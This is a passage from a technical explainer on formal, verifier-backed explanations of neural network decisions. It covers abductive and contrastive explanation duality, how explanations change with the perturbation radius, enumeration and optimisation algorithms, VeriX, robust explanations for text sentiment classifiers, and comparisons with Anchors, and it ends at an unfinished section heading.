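The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Similarly, changing only the features in $Y$ can change the prediction exactly when $\overline{Y}$ is not sufficient. This holds exactly when $\overline{Y}$ contains no abductive explanation, so that $Y$ shares a feature with every abductive explanation.

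The proof does not depend on the shape of the ball, so it also covers unrestricted explanations. Izza and colleagues trace the unrestricted result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. However, both collections must belong to the same radius, since contrastive explanations at one radius do not determine the abductive explanations at another.

If the ball contains no adversarial example, there are no contrastive explanations, but duality still holds. Every set is trivially a hitting set, so the only minimal one is the empty set, which is the only abductive explanation. Conversely, no set can hit the empty set, so there can be no contrastive explanation. Before searching for a contrastive explanation, the algorithm in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) queries the verifier with no features fixed. If there is no adversarial example,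 it reports that $\epsilon$ is too small and stops.

### What grows with the radius and what does not

Let $\epsilon < \eta$. Izza and colleagues prove two facts about these radii:

- If a set of features is sufficient at $\eta$, it is sufficient at $\epsilon$.
- If a set of features can change the prediction at $\epsilon$, it can change it at $\eta$.

The ball of radius $\epsilon$ lies inside the ball of radius $\eta$, so a guarantee for the larger ball also holds for the smaller one, and any counterexample in the smaller ball is also in the larger one.

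The smallest explanation cannot shrink as the radius grows. If the smallest explanation at radius $\eta$ has $s$ features, the same set is sufficient at a smaller radius $\epsilon$, so the smallest explanation there has at most $s$ features. By the same reasoning, the smallest contrastive explanation cannot grow as the radius grows.

The argument does not apply to subset-minimal explanations. A set that is minimal at $\eta$ is still sufficient at $\epsilon$ but may contain features that are unnecessary there, and a set that is minimal at $\epsilon$ may not be sufficient at $\eta$.

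Izza and colleagues introduce their proposition by writing that the number of weak abductive and weak contrastive explanations never decreases as the distance grows. This is true of the weak contrastive explanations, but the proposition implies that the number of weak abductive explanations, or sufficient sets, never increases. Huang and Marques-Silva write that the number of abductive explanations never decreases, which is also wrong.

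A small classifier by Izza and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim about abductive explanations. It has two features, each of which can take the value 0, 0.5 or 1, and it assigns class 0 only to the points $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The input is $(1, 1)$ and the distance is $\ell_\infty$. At radius 0.5, the only adversarial example is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which changes both features. Fixing either feature excludes it, so there are two abductive explanations, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$. At radius 1, the ball also contains $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, so changing either feature alone can change the class. Both features must therefore be fixed, and the only abductive explanation is $\{1, 2\}$.

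### The three-feature classifier at every radius

Izza and colleagues work out the explanations for their three-feature classifier only for $\ell_1$ and radius 1. Under $\ell_\infty$, a direct calculation gives them at every radius. The class is 1 as long as $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. Each free feature can move by the full $\epsilon$, so the input most likely to get class 0 has the lowest possible $x_1$ and the highest possible $x_2$ and $x_3$.

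The *critical radius* of a set $X$ is the largest radius at which $X$ is sufficient. For this classifier, the critical radii are as follows.

| Fixed features | The class can change when | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| none | $4(1 - \epsilon) < 2(1 + \epsilon)$ | 1/3 |
| {2} or {3} | $4(1 - \epsilon) < 2 + \epsilon$ | 0.4 |
| {2, 3} | $4(1 - \epsilon) < 2$ | 0.5 |
| {1} | $4 < 2(1 + \epsilon)$ | 1 |
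| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | $4 < 2 + \epsilon$ | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | never | none |

The condition $0 < x_1 < 2$ does not affect these values, because it can fail only at radius 1 or more, where no set that leaves feature 1 free is still sufficient.

A set is an abductive explanation when it is sufficient but freeing any one of its features makes it insufficient. This means $\epsilon$ must be at most the set's critical radius and larger than the critical radius of every set obtained by dropping one feature. For example, $\{1, 2\}$ has critical radius 2, while $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ have critical radii 1 and 0.4, so $\{1, 2\}$ is an explanation for radii above 1 and up to 2. Applying the same test to all eight sets gives this table.

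| Radius | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations | Number of sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set | 8 |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 7 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | 5 |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} | 4 |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 3 |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

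As the radius grows, the number of sufficient sets only falls, while the size of the smallest explanation only rises, from 0 to 1, 2 and finally 3. The number of abductive explanations both rises and falls, going from 1 to 3, then 2, 1, 2 and 1.

Each set of features is an explanation over at most one range of radii. As the radius grows, the set becomes an explanation when the last of its proper subsets stops being sufficient, and remains one until it stops being sufficient itself. The number of explanations at a given radius is the number of these ranges that contain it. When $\{1\}$ stops being sufficient just above radius 1, two sets that contain it, $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$, become minimal, so the count rises. When $\{2, 3\}$ stops being sufficient just above 0.5, the count falls because the only larger set, $\{1, 2, 3\}$, still contains the sufficient set $\{1\}$ and so is not minimal.

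The deletion algorithm can therefore return a smaller set at a larger radius. Suppose it tries the features in numerical order. At $\epsilon = 0.45$, it can free feature 1, since $4x_1$ is at least $4 \cdot 0.55 = 2.2$, which exceeds 2. It must then keep features 2 and 3, because moving either one up to 1.45 raises their sum to 2.45, which exceeds 2.2. It returns $\{2, 3\}$. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, it must keep feature 1, because $x_1$ can fall to 0.4, where $4x_1$ is only 1.6. It can then free the other two, whose sum reaches at most 3.2, and it returns $\{1\}$. The set $\{1\}$ is also sufficient at 0.45, but the algorithm misses it there because it tries feature 1 first and frees it.

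A feature can also disappear from the explanations as the radius grows and later reappear. Features 2 and 3 both appear in some explanation at radius 0.45, in none at 0.6, and again at 1.5. Izza and colleagues give another example, with three features and $\ell_1$ distance, in which the explanations at radius 1 are $\{2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$. At radius 1.5 only $\{1, 3\}$ is left, so feature 2, which alone guaranteed the class at radius 1, is no longer in any explanation. A claim that a feature is irrelevant to a decision therefore needs to specify the radius.

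### Listing all the explanations

No abductive explanation contains another, which limits how many there can be. Emanuel Sperner proved that a collection of subsets of $m$ features has at most $\binom{m}{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}$ members if none contains another. For three features the limit is 3, which the classifier above reaches between radii 1/3 and 0.4. For an image of 784 pixels the limit exceeds $10^{234}$.

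Duality makes it possible to list the explanations without testing every set. Izza and colleagues propose adapting MARCO, an algorithm for listing minimal sets of contradictory constraints. In outline, it works like this:

1. Pick a set of fixed features that no earlier result has ruled out, and query the verifier.
2. If the set is sufficient, shrink it to an abductive explanation and rule out every set that contains that explanation.
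3. If it is not sufficient, shrink the free features to a contrastive explanation and rule out every set that fixes none of them.
4. Stop when no set is left.

For the three-feature classifier at $\epsilon = 0.45$, the empty set is not sufficient, and shrinking the free features can give the contrastive explanation $\{1, 2\}$, so any remaining set must include feature 1 or feature 2. The set $\{1\}$ is sufficient and minimal, which rules out every other set containing feature 1. The set $\{2\}$ is not sufficient, and the features it leaves free form the contrastive explanation $\{1, 3\}$. This leaves only $\{2, 3\}$, which is the other abductive explanation. Sets that the algorithm rules out stay excluded for the rest of the run, but only at this radius.

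A proof that a set is sufficient remains valid at every smaller radius, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger one. To find explanations at several radii, one can therefore start with the largest radius and begin each later deletion run from the explanation found in the previous run. That set is already sufficient, so the algorithm only has to remove features that are no longer needed, and the resulting explanations are nested. For the three-feature classifier, such a series could go from $\{1, 2, 3\}$ at radius 3 to $\{1, 2\}$ at 1.5, $\{1\}$ at 0.45 and the empty set at 0.3. Separate runs at each radius might not give nested sets, as the change from $\{2, 3\}$ to $\{1\}$ shows.

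### Measured sizes: a handwritten zero

Wu and colleagues varied the $\ell_\infty$ radius for one image, a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten "0" from the MNIST dataset of digits. They lowered the radius from 100% of the brightness range to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points, then to 5%, and coloured each pixel by the radius at which it became free.

At a radius of 100%, where free pixels can take any brightness, the explanation for this image already leaves some pixels free. More pixels become free at each smaller radius, and at 5% the pixels still fixed roughly trace the shape of the digit. At 1% every pixel is free, so no change of up to 1% per pixel alters the classification. The nearest adversarial example must therefore be more than 1% away, and it is at most 5% away because some pixels are still fixed at that radius.

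A pixel stays fixed in an explanation because changing it *together with* the free pixels can alter the prediction, though changing it alone may not. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the pixels in the 5% explanation as ones that cannot change even by 5% without changing the prediction. At radius 0.35, for example, the three-feature classifier has $\{1\}$ as an explanation, but its only contrastive explanation is $\{1, 2, 3\}$, so all three features have to move before the class changes.

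The map also assigns each pixel a single threshold, below which the pixel is free and above which it is fixed. This makes sense only if the explanations are nested. Even then, the thresholds depend on the traversal order. In the three-feature classifier, feature 2 becomes free at radius 2 if the series continues with $\{1, 3\}$, but only at radius 1 if it continues with $\{1, 2\}$.

### Measured sizes: film reviews

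For text, the smallest explanation can reach its maximum size at a small radius. In the "lord of the rings" review from La Malfa and colleagues, it already includes all ten words at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Fixing any nine words is therefore not sufficient, so by duality each word is a contrastive explanation on its own. Moving the vector for a single "of" or "the" by at most 0.1, with the other nine words unchanged, can reverse the predicted sentiment, although the new vector need not belong to any actual word.

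La Malfa and colleagues also plotted explanation size against the radius for two reviews, one classified correctly and one incorrectly. The network read up to 50 words and was 89% accurate on the test set. They made the same plots for k-NN boxes, where each box is the smallest axis-aligned box around the vectors of a word's $k$ nearest words. The explanations grew with both $\epsilon$ and $k$. They were minimum-cost explanations, found with a hitting-set or branch-and-bound algorithm, so with equal costs their size could not have fallen as $\epsilon$ increased. The same monotonicity argument applies to $k$, because adding a neighbour never shrinks a box. The plots also show how fast the explanations grew, except for some ranges of $\epsilon$ where the computation timed out.

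### Measured sizes: larger image networks

Izza and colleagues measured restricted explanations on six image networks, using 25 random images for each. Three networks classified MNIST digits, and three classified traffic-sign photographs from the GTSRB dataset, scaled to 32 by 32 pixels. The largest digit network had about 10,000 neurons and the largest traffic-sign network about 95,000. The averages below come from their SwiftXplain algorithm.

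| Network | Pixels in the image | Pixels in the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 447 | 44% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 1,024 | 313 | 31% |
| Traffic signs, large convolutional | 1,024 | 174 | 17% |
| Digits, small fully connected | 784 | 180 | 23% |
| Digits, larger fully connected | 784 | 229 | 29% |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 116 | 15% |

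They contrast these figures with unrestricted explanations, which they say often contain up to 65–75% of the features. This suggests that the restriction makes explanations much shorter, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the radius because the unrestricted figure is a general remark, not a measurement on these six networks.

The rows also can't be compared with each other, because Izza and colleagues chose a different radius for each network and dataset. For digits alone, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.15. A convolutional network with a 15% explanation may depend on fewer pixels than a fully connected one with 29%, or its radius may have been smaller relative to the distance of its nearest adversarial examples.

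Explanation size also determines which algorithm is fastest. Deletion always makes one query per feature. Dichotomic search puts the features in order and uses repeated halving to find the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient when fixed. The last feature in that stretch belongs in the explanation, the features after it can be freed, and the search repeats to find the next one. Finding each feature in the explanation takes about $\log_2 m$ queries, or roughly ten for a 784-pixel image, so dichotomic search uses fewer queries than deletion only if the explanation has fewer than about 80 pixels. Even the 116-pixel average is above that, which fits Izza and colleagues' finding that plain dichotomic search always needed more queries than there were pixels.

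SwiftXplain avoids the problem by testing many stretches at once, on up to 60 processor cores. It needed between 45 and 183 rounds of simultaneous queries on average, compared with 784 or 1,024 consecutive queries for the deletion algorithm. On the large traffic-sign network and the convolutional digit network, deletion finished none of the images within four hours, while SwiftXplain averaged 74 and 86 minutes.

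### How authors choose the radius

A useful radius lies between two limits. The explanation is empty when the radius is below the critical radius of the empty set, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it is the entire input once the radius is large enough for every feature to change the class alone. For the three-feature classifier under $\ell_\infty$, these limits are 1/3 and 2. For the film review, the upper limit is below 0.1.

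Bisection can find both limits, because a set that fails at one radius fails at all larger ones. The upper limit should be easier to find, since each query for it has only one free feature. Both limits depend on the input as well as the network. A radius that gives a useful explanation for one image may give an empty explanation for another and one with nearly every feature for a third, so the average explanation size at a fixed radius can mix very different cases.

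Within these limits, authors have justified their choice of radius in several ways, one of which is the noise the system is likely to meet. Wu and colleagues used 5% for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and they relate this figure to modest disturbances such as weather-related changes in brightness. This assumes a known limit on how much the disturbance can change each pixel. A slight dimming of the whole picture fits that assumption, but shifting the camera by one pixel would change pixels along the edge of a white line by far more than 5%.

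The guarantee also holds only if the noise leaves the fixed pixels unchanged. A change in brightness due to weather affects every pixel, including those in the explanation, so the guarantee does not cover it. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such changes will not compromise taxiing. If the verifier found even one counterexample while computing an explanation, some change of at most 5% per pixel pushes the estimate outside its tolerance, so only an empty explanation would support their conclusion.

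Huang and Marques-Silva suggest choosing $\epsilon$ according to the coverage intended for the explanation or the degree of robustness intended for the input. This assumes that someone can say in advance how far from the input the explanation should apply, and that the same radius is comparable across features. The second assumption is reasonable for pixels, but the five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks include distances, angles and speeds, so a radius of 0.05 on their normalised scales allows a physically different change in each. Rescaling one input would change the explanations even if the network's decisions stayed the same.

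Wu and colleagues' map of the handwritten zero shows several radii together and leaves the choice to the user. They recommend it because a large radius frees very few pixels and a small one frees nearly all of them. The map needs a separate computation for every radius, and the user needs some reason to prefer one radius over another. If the user just picks the most readable picture, the explanation's small size is no evidence that the network's decision depends on few pixels.

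La Malfa and colleagues ran most of their experiments with k-NN boxes because they found $k$ easier to interpret and tune than $\epsilon$, and because verification was faster. "The 25 nearest words" is easier to picture than a distance of 0.05 between word vectors. With $k$ fixed, the box is small for a word with many close neighbours and large for an isolated one. Choosing $k$ therefore means assuming that the number of neighbours is a fair measure of how much a word should be allowed to change, and that the network's word vectors place suitable replacements nearby.

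## How do optimal robust explanations work for text classifiers?

An optimal robust explanation of a text classifier's decision is a set of words that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision however the other words vary within a permitted region. Among all such sets, it is the one that minimizes an objective function. La Malfa and colleagues applied this to sentiment classifiers, networks that label a film review or a tweet as positive or negative.

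### Words as features

An *embedding* turns each word into a vector of $d$ numbers. A text $t = (w_1, \dots, w_l)$ becomes a sequence of vectors $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$, which the network $M$ maps to a class. The features are the words, so fixing a word fixes all $d$ of its numbers. La Malfa and colleagues used $d = 5$, so a 50-word text gives the network 250 inputs but has only 50 features that an explanation can include.

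Let $\mathcal{B}(w)$ be the region in which the vector of a free word $w$ may move. A set $E$ of words is a robust explanation if

$$\forall x':\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x'_i = x_i \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \notin E} x'_i \in \mathcal{B}(w_i)\Big) \;\rightarrow\; M(x') = M(x).$$

If $C(w)$ is the positive cost of word $w$, an optimal robust explanation minimises the total $\sum_{i \in E} C(w_i)$.

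The number of words and their order stay the same. The guarantee covers replacing a word but not inserting one, which would push every later word into a new position. Insertions can make a guarantee impossible, as *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows with a classifier that checks whether a string has more As than Bs. The string AA passes, but AABBB contains AA and fails. If an explanation is a substring that must guarantee the class of every string containing it, AA has no explanation. When the length is fixed, the whole text is always a sufficient explanation.

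### The ε-ball and the k-NN box

La Malfa and colleagues define two kinds of region. One is the *ε-ball* around a word's vector, which has the same size for every word and may contain many other words or none.

The *k-NN box* allows each of the $d$ coordinates to take any value between the lowest and highest among the $k$ words nearest to $w$. Taken literally, the definition counts $w$ as its own nearest neighbour, since its distance from itself is 0.

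Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, and the three nearest words to "lovely" are "lovely" itself, "charming" and "sweet". The box around their vectors runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 1.5 in the second. Suppose also that, with the rest of the text fixed, the network classifies the text as positive as long as the first coordinate minus the second is at most 1.5.

| Point | Vector | First minus second coordinate | Class |
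|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | (1, 1) | 0 | positive |
| "charming" | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | positive |
| "sweet" | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | positive |
| a corner of the box | (2, 0.4) | 1.6 | negative |

All three permitted words keep the class positive, but the corner changes it. The verifier returns the corner as a counterexample, so "lovely" has to stay in the explanation.

Word substitution on its own is a smaller, finite set of changes. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certifying text classifiers against synonym attacks, gives each word $w_i$ a set $S(w_i)$ of near neighbours and defines the possible texts as

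$$S_{adv}(x) = \{(w'_1, \dots, w'_l) : w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\}.$$

If $S(w_i)$ contains the same neighbours that define the box, every text in this set lies inside the boxes, so a proof over the boxes covers every substitution from the $k$ nearest words, including substitutions at several positions at once. But a counterexample in the boxes may not match any real sentence, so the explanation may be longer than one that only had to cover word substitutions.

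Wu and colleagues call the k-NN perturbation space "intrinsically discrete" because it is built from a finite set of nearby words. That set only determines the edges of the box. By La Malfa and colleagues' definition, a free word's vector may take any value inside the box.

A verifier can handle the box easily because it needs only a lower and an upper bound on each input. Trying every text would be infeasible, since 25 candidates for each of 50 free words give about $10^{70}$ possible texts. The region formed by all weighted averages of the neighbours' vectors would fit more tightly and exclude the corner in the example, but La Malfa and colleagues chose the box because robustness checks run faster on it.

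### Finding the cheapest set with hitting sets

The deletion algorithm needs only one query per word, but it may return a set that is minimal without being the cheapest. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two slower algorithms that find the true optimum. One of them relies on the fact that every sufficient set must share a word with every set of changes that alters the prediction:

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
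2. Find the cheapest set $E$ that shares at least one word with every counterexample on the list.
3. Ask the verifier whether $E$ is sufficient. If it is, return $E$.
4. Otherwise, take the counterexample, add the set of words it changes to the list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a classifier labels the invented review "slow but lovely Varda film" positive, and the prediction can change in three ways: by changing "lovely" alone, "slow" and "but" together, or "but" and "Varda" together. The algorithm starts without this information. If all words have equal costs, a run could go as follows.

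| Round | Candidate to keep fixed | Words the counterexample changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | slow, but, film |
| 2 | film | but, Varda |
| 3 | but | slow, lovely |
| 4 | slow, but | lovely |
| 5 | but, lovely | none exists |

In round 5, "but" and "lovely" form the only two-word set that meets all four recorded counterexamples. The verifier proves it sufficient, and the algorithm returns it.

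The result is optimal because every sufficient set must contain at least one word changed by each counterexample on the list, and the candidate has the lowest objective value of any set that does. The algorithm never repeats a candidate, since each new counterexample changes only words outside the current candidate.

La Malfa and colleagues found that this method often failed to finish on their networks, especially with large regions. They added a search for *sparse attacks*, counterexamples that change few words. The search picks $k$ features at random, moves them in the direction that most quickly raises the network's error, and keeps the attacks that change the class. It then repeats this with a smaller $k$.

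A short counterexample rules out more candidates than a long one. In round 1 above, the changed words included "film", which was not needed to change the class, so the algorithm wasted round 2 on keeping "film" fixed. If the attacks had found all three minimal changes in the first round, the next candidate would have been "but" and "lovely", and the run would have taken two queries instead of five. The attacks cannot make the guarantee false, because the algorithm returns a set only after the verifier has proved it sufficient.

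### Finding the cheapest set by branch and bound

The other algorithm looks for the set of words with the highest total cost that can all be free at once, and the remaining words form the lowest-cost explanation. In logic, such an explanation is a *minimum satisfying assignment*, the lowest-cost choice of values for some variables that makes a formula true whatever values the other variables take. Here the formula is "if the input lies in the permitted region, the network gives the original class."

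The algorithm goes through the words, trying each one as free and then as fixed, and remembers the best free set so far. Two shortcuts reduce the work. A step called *shrink* removes any word that can't be free together with the words already freed. The algorithm also abandons a branch if freeing all its remaining words would not beat the best set so far. On the same review it runs like this:

1. Free "slow". The verifier proves that the class stays the same. *Shrink* then rules out "but" and "lovely", which leaves "Varda" and "film".
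2. Free "Varda" and then "film". Both succeed, so the best free set has three words.
3. Go back and fix "Varda" with "slow" still free. Only "film" remains, for a total of two, so abandon this branch.
4. Go back further and fix "slow". Four words remain, which could beat three, so continue.
5. Free "but". *Shrink* rules out "lovely" and "Varda", so this branch can reach only two.
6. Fix "but" as well. Three words remain, which can at best equal the record, so stop.

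The best free set is "slow", "Varda" and "film", and the explanation is again "but" and "lovely".

### Why both algorithms can take exponential time

With $l$ words there are $2^l$ possible sets, and the shortcuts do not always help. Suppose the class of a ten-word text changes exactly when at least five words change. Fixing any six words is then sufficient, but fixing only five never is. To rule out a set of five fixed words, the hitting-set algorithm needs a counterexample that changes exactly the five free words. There are 252 sets of five, so it needs 252 counterexamples. For a 50-word text with a threshold of 25, it needs more than $10^{14}$. Branch and bound does little better. On the ten-word text it quickly finds four words that can be free together, but it has to try more than a hundred other combinations of four before it can rule out five.

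Each query is NP-hard, and so is finding a minimum-weight hitting set. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this difficulty, because *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding a smallest explanation within an $\epsilon$-ball is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for ReLU networks, including those with continuous inputs. For $n$ features, even guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of $n^{1/2 - \gamma}$ of the smallest size is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for every $\gamma > 0$.

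### Requiring or forbidding words

Both algorithms can also search under constraints. An *include constraint* requires certain words to be in the explanation, and an *exclude constraint* keeps certain words out. Including words never makes the problem unsolvable, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when words are added, but excluding words can make it unsolvable. In the Varda review, the smallest explanation without "but" is "slow", "lovely" and "Varda". No explanation exists without "lovely", because changing that word alone can reverse the decision.

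One can exclude a word by giving it a weight greater than the combined weight of all the permitted words. If the explanation with the lowest total weight still contains that word, every explanation contains it.

La Malfa and colleagues use exclude constraints to test for bias. The user names protected words that should not affect the decision, such as a director's name. They call a decision biased if changing only the protected words, within the permitted region, can alter it. They prove that this happens exactly when every robust explanation contains a protected word. Under this definition, the decision on the Varda review is unbiased with respect to "Varda", because changing the name can help reverse the decision only if the word "but" changes too.

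Their proof implies that the test needs only one query, which fixes every unprotected word, frees the protected ones and checks whether the class can change. The full search is useful for finding the shortest explanation without protected words when one exists. With either method, a verdict of "unbiased" applies only within the chosen region.

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the test found bias in the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". Every explanation had to include "Derrida", and the published one fixes seven of the ten words. The test also found bias involving proper names in two film reviews, using k-NN boxes with $k = 27$ for a review of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and $k = 375$ for one that names Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor. A box around 375 words is large, and the point in it that changes the class need not correspond to a name or any other word. These findings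 show that the network is sensitive to the vector in the name's position, but not that it would classify the review differently if it named another director.

Include constraints can repair an unproven explanation from a heuristic method. The algorithm keeps the heuristic's words and adds the smallest set of words that makes the explanation sufficient. If a heuristic picks "lovely" for the Varda review, the repair adds "but". If it picks "slow" and "lovely", the repair adds either "but" or "Varda". Adding "but" makes "slow" superfluous. Because a repair never removes words, its result need not be an abductive explanation.

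### The experiments of 2021

La Malfa and colleagues tested the method on 40 texts from each of three collections: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews; Twitter posts; and longer film reviews from IMDB. Half the texts from each collection were positive and half negative. They deliberately included strongly worded texts and hard cases such as double negations, so the results illustrate what the method can do but can't be used to estimate how often typical texts get short explanations.

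| | SST | Twitter | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 10–50 | 10–50 | 25–100 |
| Network parameters | 1,300–10,000 | 3,000–18,000 | 5,000–17,000 |
| Test accuracy | 82–89% | 77–81% | 69–81% |

The networks had three to six layers and were either fully connected or convolutional. Two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify, answered the queries. Marabou was fast on fully connected ReLU networks but used a lot of memory on convolutional ones. Neurify, which tracks ranges of values symbolically, was more efficient on convolutional networks but accepted inputs only as square grids, which is awkward for text.

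La Malfa and colleagues' appendix gives sizes and times for $\epsilon$-balls as figures such as "5 ± 5" words, most likely the midpoint of a range and half its width. The ranges below assume that reading.

| Radius | Words in the explanation | Time, branch and bound | Time, hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–10 | 0.2–16 seconds | 0.01–127 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1–10 | 0.3–352 seconds | 5–675 seconds |
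| 0.1 | 5–10 | 0.6 seconds to 85 minutes | 28 seconds to 118 minutes |

At a radius of 0.01, at least one text had an empty explanation, while at 0.1 every explanation had at least five words. The longest computation times rose much faster than the explanation sizes.

Neither algorithm was always faster. La Malfa and colleagues also list running times for individual texts, with a limit of two hours.

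| Text | Radius | Hitting sets alone | With sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 88 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115 s | 10 s | 0.4 s |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | timeout | 79 s | 0.8 s |
| a tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | timeout | 1,521 s | 0.4 s |
| a misspelt tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | timeout | 159 s | 931 s |

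Sparse attacks made the hitting-set method workable in three of the five cases. Branch and bound finished in under a second on three texts, probably because very few of their words could be freed and *shrink* eliminated the rest almost immediately. The 88 seconds for "insanely hilarious!" seems long, since two words have only four subsets. Either the individual queries were slow or the network also treated the blank padding after the text as features.

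La Malfa and colleagues judged that explanations fit the sentiment better when they came from more accurate networks or from networks that read longer texts. Weaker networks produced explanations with words such as "film" and "and". They also used explanations to study errors, such as one network's labelling of "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. They concluded that the network relied on "not" as a negative word and missed the double negation. That reading is plausible, but the proof only establishes which words are enough for the label, not how the network combined them.

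### Anchors and its precision

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) had proposed explanations of a similar form, with a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. An anchor is a set of words whose presence makes the prediction very likely to stay the same. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which their network labels positive, the anchor is "not" and "bad".

The definition depends on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of altered texts. In the original version, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech and favour words with similar meanings. The *precision* of an anchor $A$ is the share of altered texts containing its words that keep the original prediction:

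$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\big(f(z) = f(x)\big).$$

*Coverage* is the probability that a text drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ contains the anchor's words. Among the anchors with a precision of at least 0.95, the algorithm looks for one with high coverage. It estimates precision by running the model on samples, so the anchor it finds meets the 0.95 threshold only with high probability.

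If $\mathcal{D}$ generates only texts inside the permitted region, every robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1. However, high precision does not guarantee robustness. If one in 250 equally likely replacements changes the class, the anchor has a precision of 0.996 but is not robust.

La Malfa and colleagues checked how often anchors happened to be robust, using k-NN boxes with $k = 15$ for fully connected networks and $k = 25$ for convolutional ones. A language model generated the altered texts for Anchors.

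| Network and dataset | Average precision of the anchors | Share that are robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

These results are from 2021 and cover only small networks and few texts. If each test on a fully connected network used 40 texts, the first two shares represent five and three anchors, respectively.

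La Malfa and colleagues expected precise anchors to be fairly robust, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts that the language model can generate. But most points in the boxes are not words, so no language model would generate them. An anchor can therefore fail the test because either a rare but real replacement word or a point between words changes the class. Only the first kind of failure matters to someone who cares about actual sentences, and the experiment does not separate the two. Rerunning the network on real words from each box would have shown how many failures involve actual texts. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never meant to guarantee robustness, and they offer their include constraints as a way to add that guarantee.

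### Transformers and language models in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these experiments had at most about 20,000 parameters, and none was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Later work has handled transformers only by giving up part of the guarantee or proving something narrower.

Bassan and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer from 2018, to output a set of words along with each prediction, without proving that those words guarantee the prediction. They rewarded the model for choosing small sets that preserve the prediction. On IMDB reviews, the sets contained 29% of the input on average, and the prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases when a placeholder token replaced everything else. With random replacements, the sets contained 50% of the input, and the prediction stayed the same in 96% of cases. Producing a set takes about a millisecond, and accuracy on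 IMDB fell by less than one percentage point. But replacing the free words with a placeholder tests only one alternative text, and random replacement tests only a sample, so neither rules out a counterexample.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that tries to prove that a fixed string determines a transformer's output, whatever string of limited length follows it. The fixed string is then close to an unrestricted sufficient set, because the later tokens can take any value. The algorithm bounds the influence of these free tokens instead of searching through their possible values, so its running time grows only polynomially with the lengths of the two strings. Stambler and colleagues tested it on a single-layer transformer. The fixed tokens have to form one block at the start, so the method doesn't select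 the important words of an ordinary sentence.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but verifies only a small part of the network and explicitly does not aim to verify a whole language model. It removes the model's normalisation steps after training and replaces some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, with short programs. A solver then checks a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, over a declared set of 1,280 prompts.

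No one seems to have published a word-level explanation with a proof for a complete language model of practical size. The larger networks for which De Palma and colleagues computed verified explanations are image classifiers.

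## How does VeriX explain image and aircraft-taxiing networks?

Wu and colleagues built VeriX, short for "verified explainability", to compute distance-restricted explanations for networks that take images as input. VeriX runs the deletion algorithm over the pixels and sends each query to the verifier Marabou. Wu and colleagues also extended the definition to networks that output a number, found a use for the counterexamples, and added a rule for deciding which pixel to test next.

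### The definition

Let $A$ be the fixed features of an input $x$ and $B$ the free ones. VeriX requires that

$$\forall x'_B:\quad \lVert x_B - x'_B \rVert_p \le \epsilon \;\rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta,$$

where $x'$ combines the original values on $A$ with the changed values on $B$, and $p$ is 1, 2 or $\infty$. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the class label and $\delta = 0$. For a regression network, $\delta$ is the tolerance on the output, as in the verifier query. The explanation must also be subset-minimal.

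Unlike a larger $\epsilon$, a larger $\delta$ makes the guarantee easier to meet. If fixing a set of features keeps the output within 0.1 of its original value, it also keeps it within 0.5, so the smallest explanation never grows as $\delta$ rises. The size of an explanation for a regression network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

### A run with nine features

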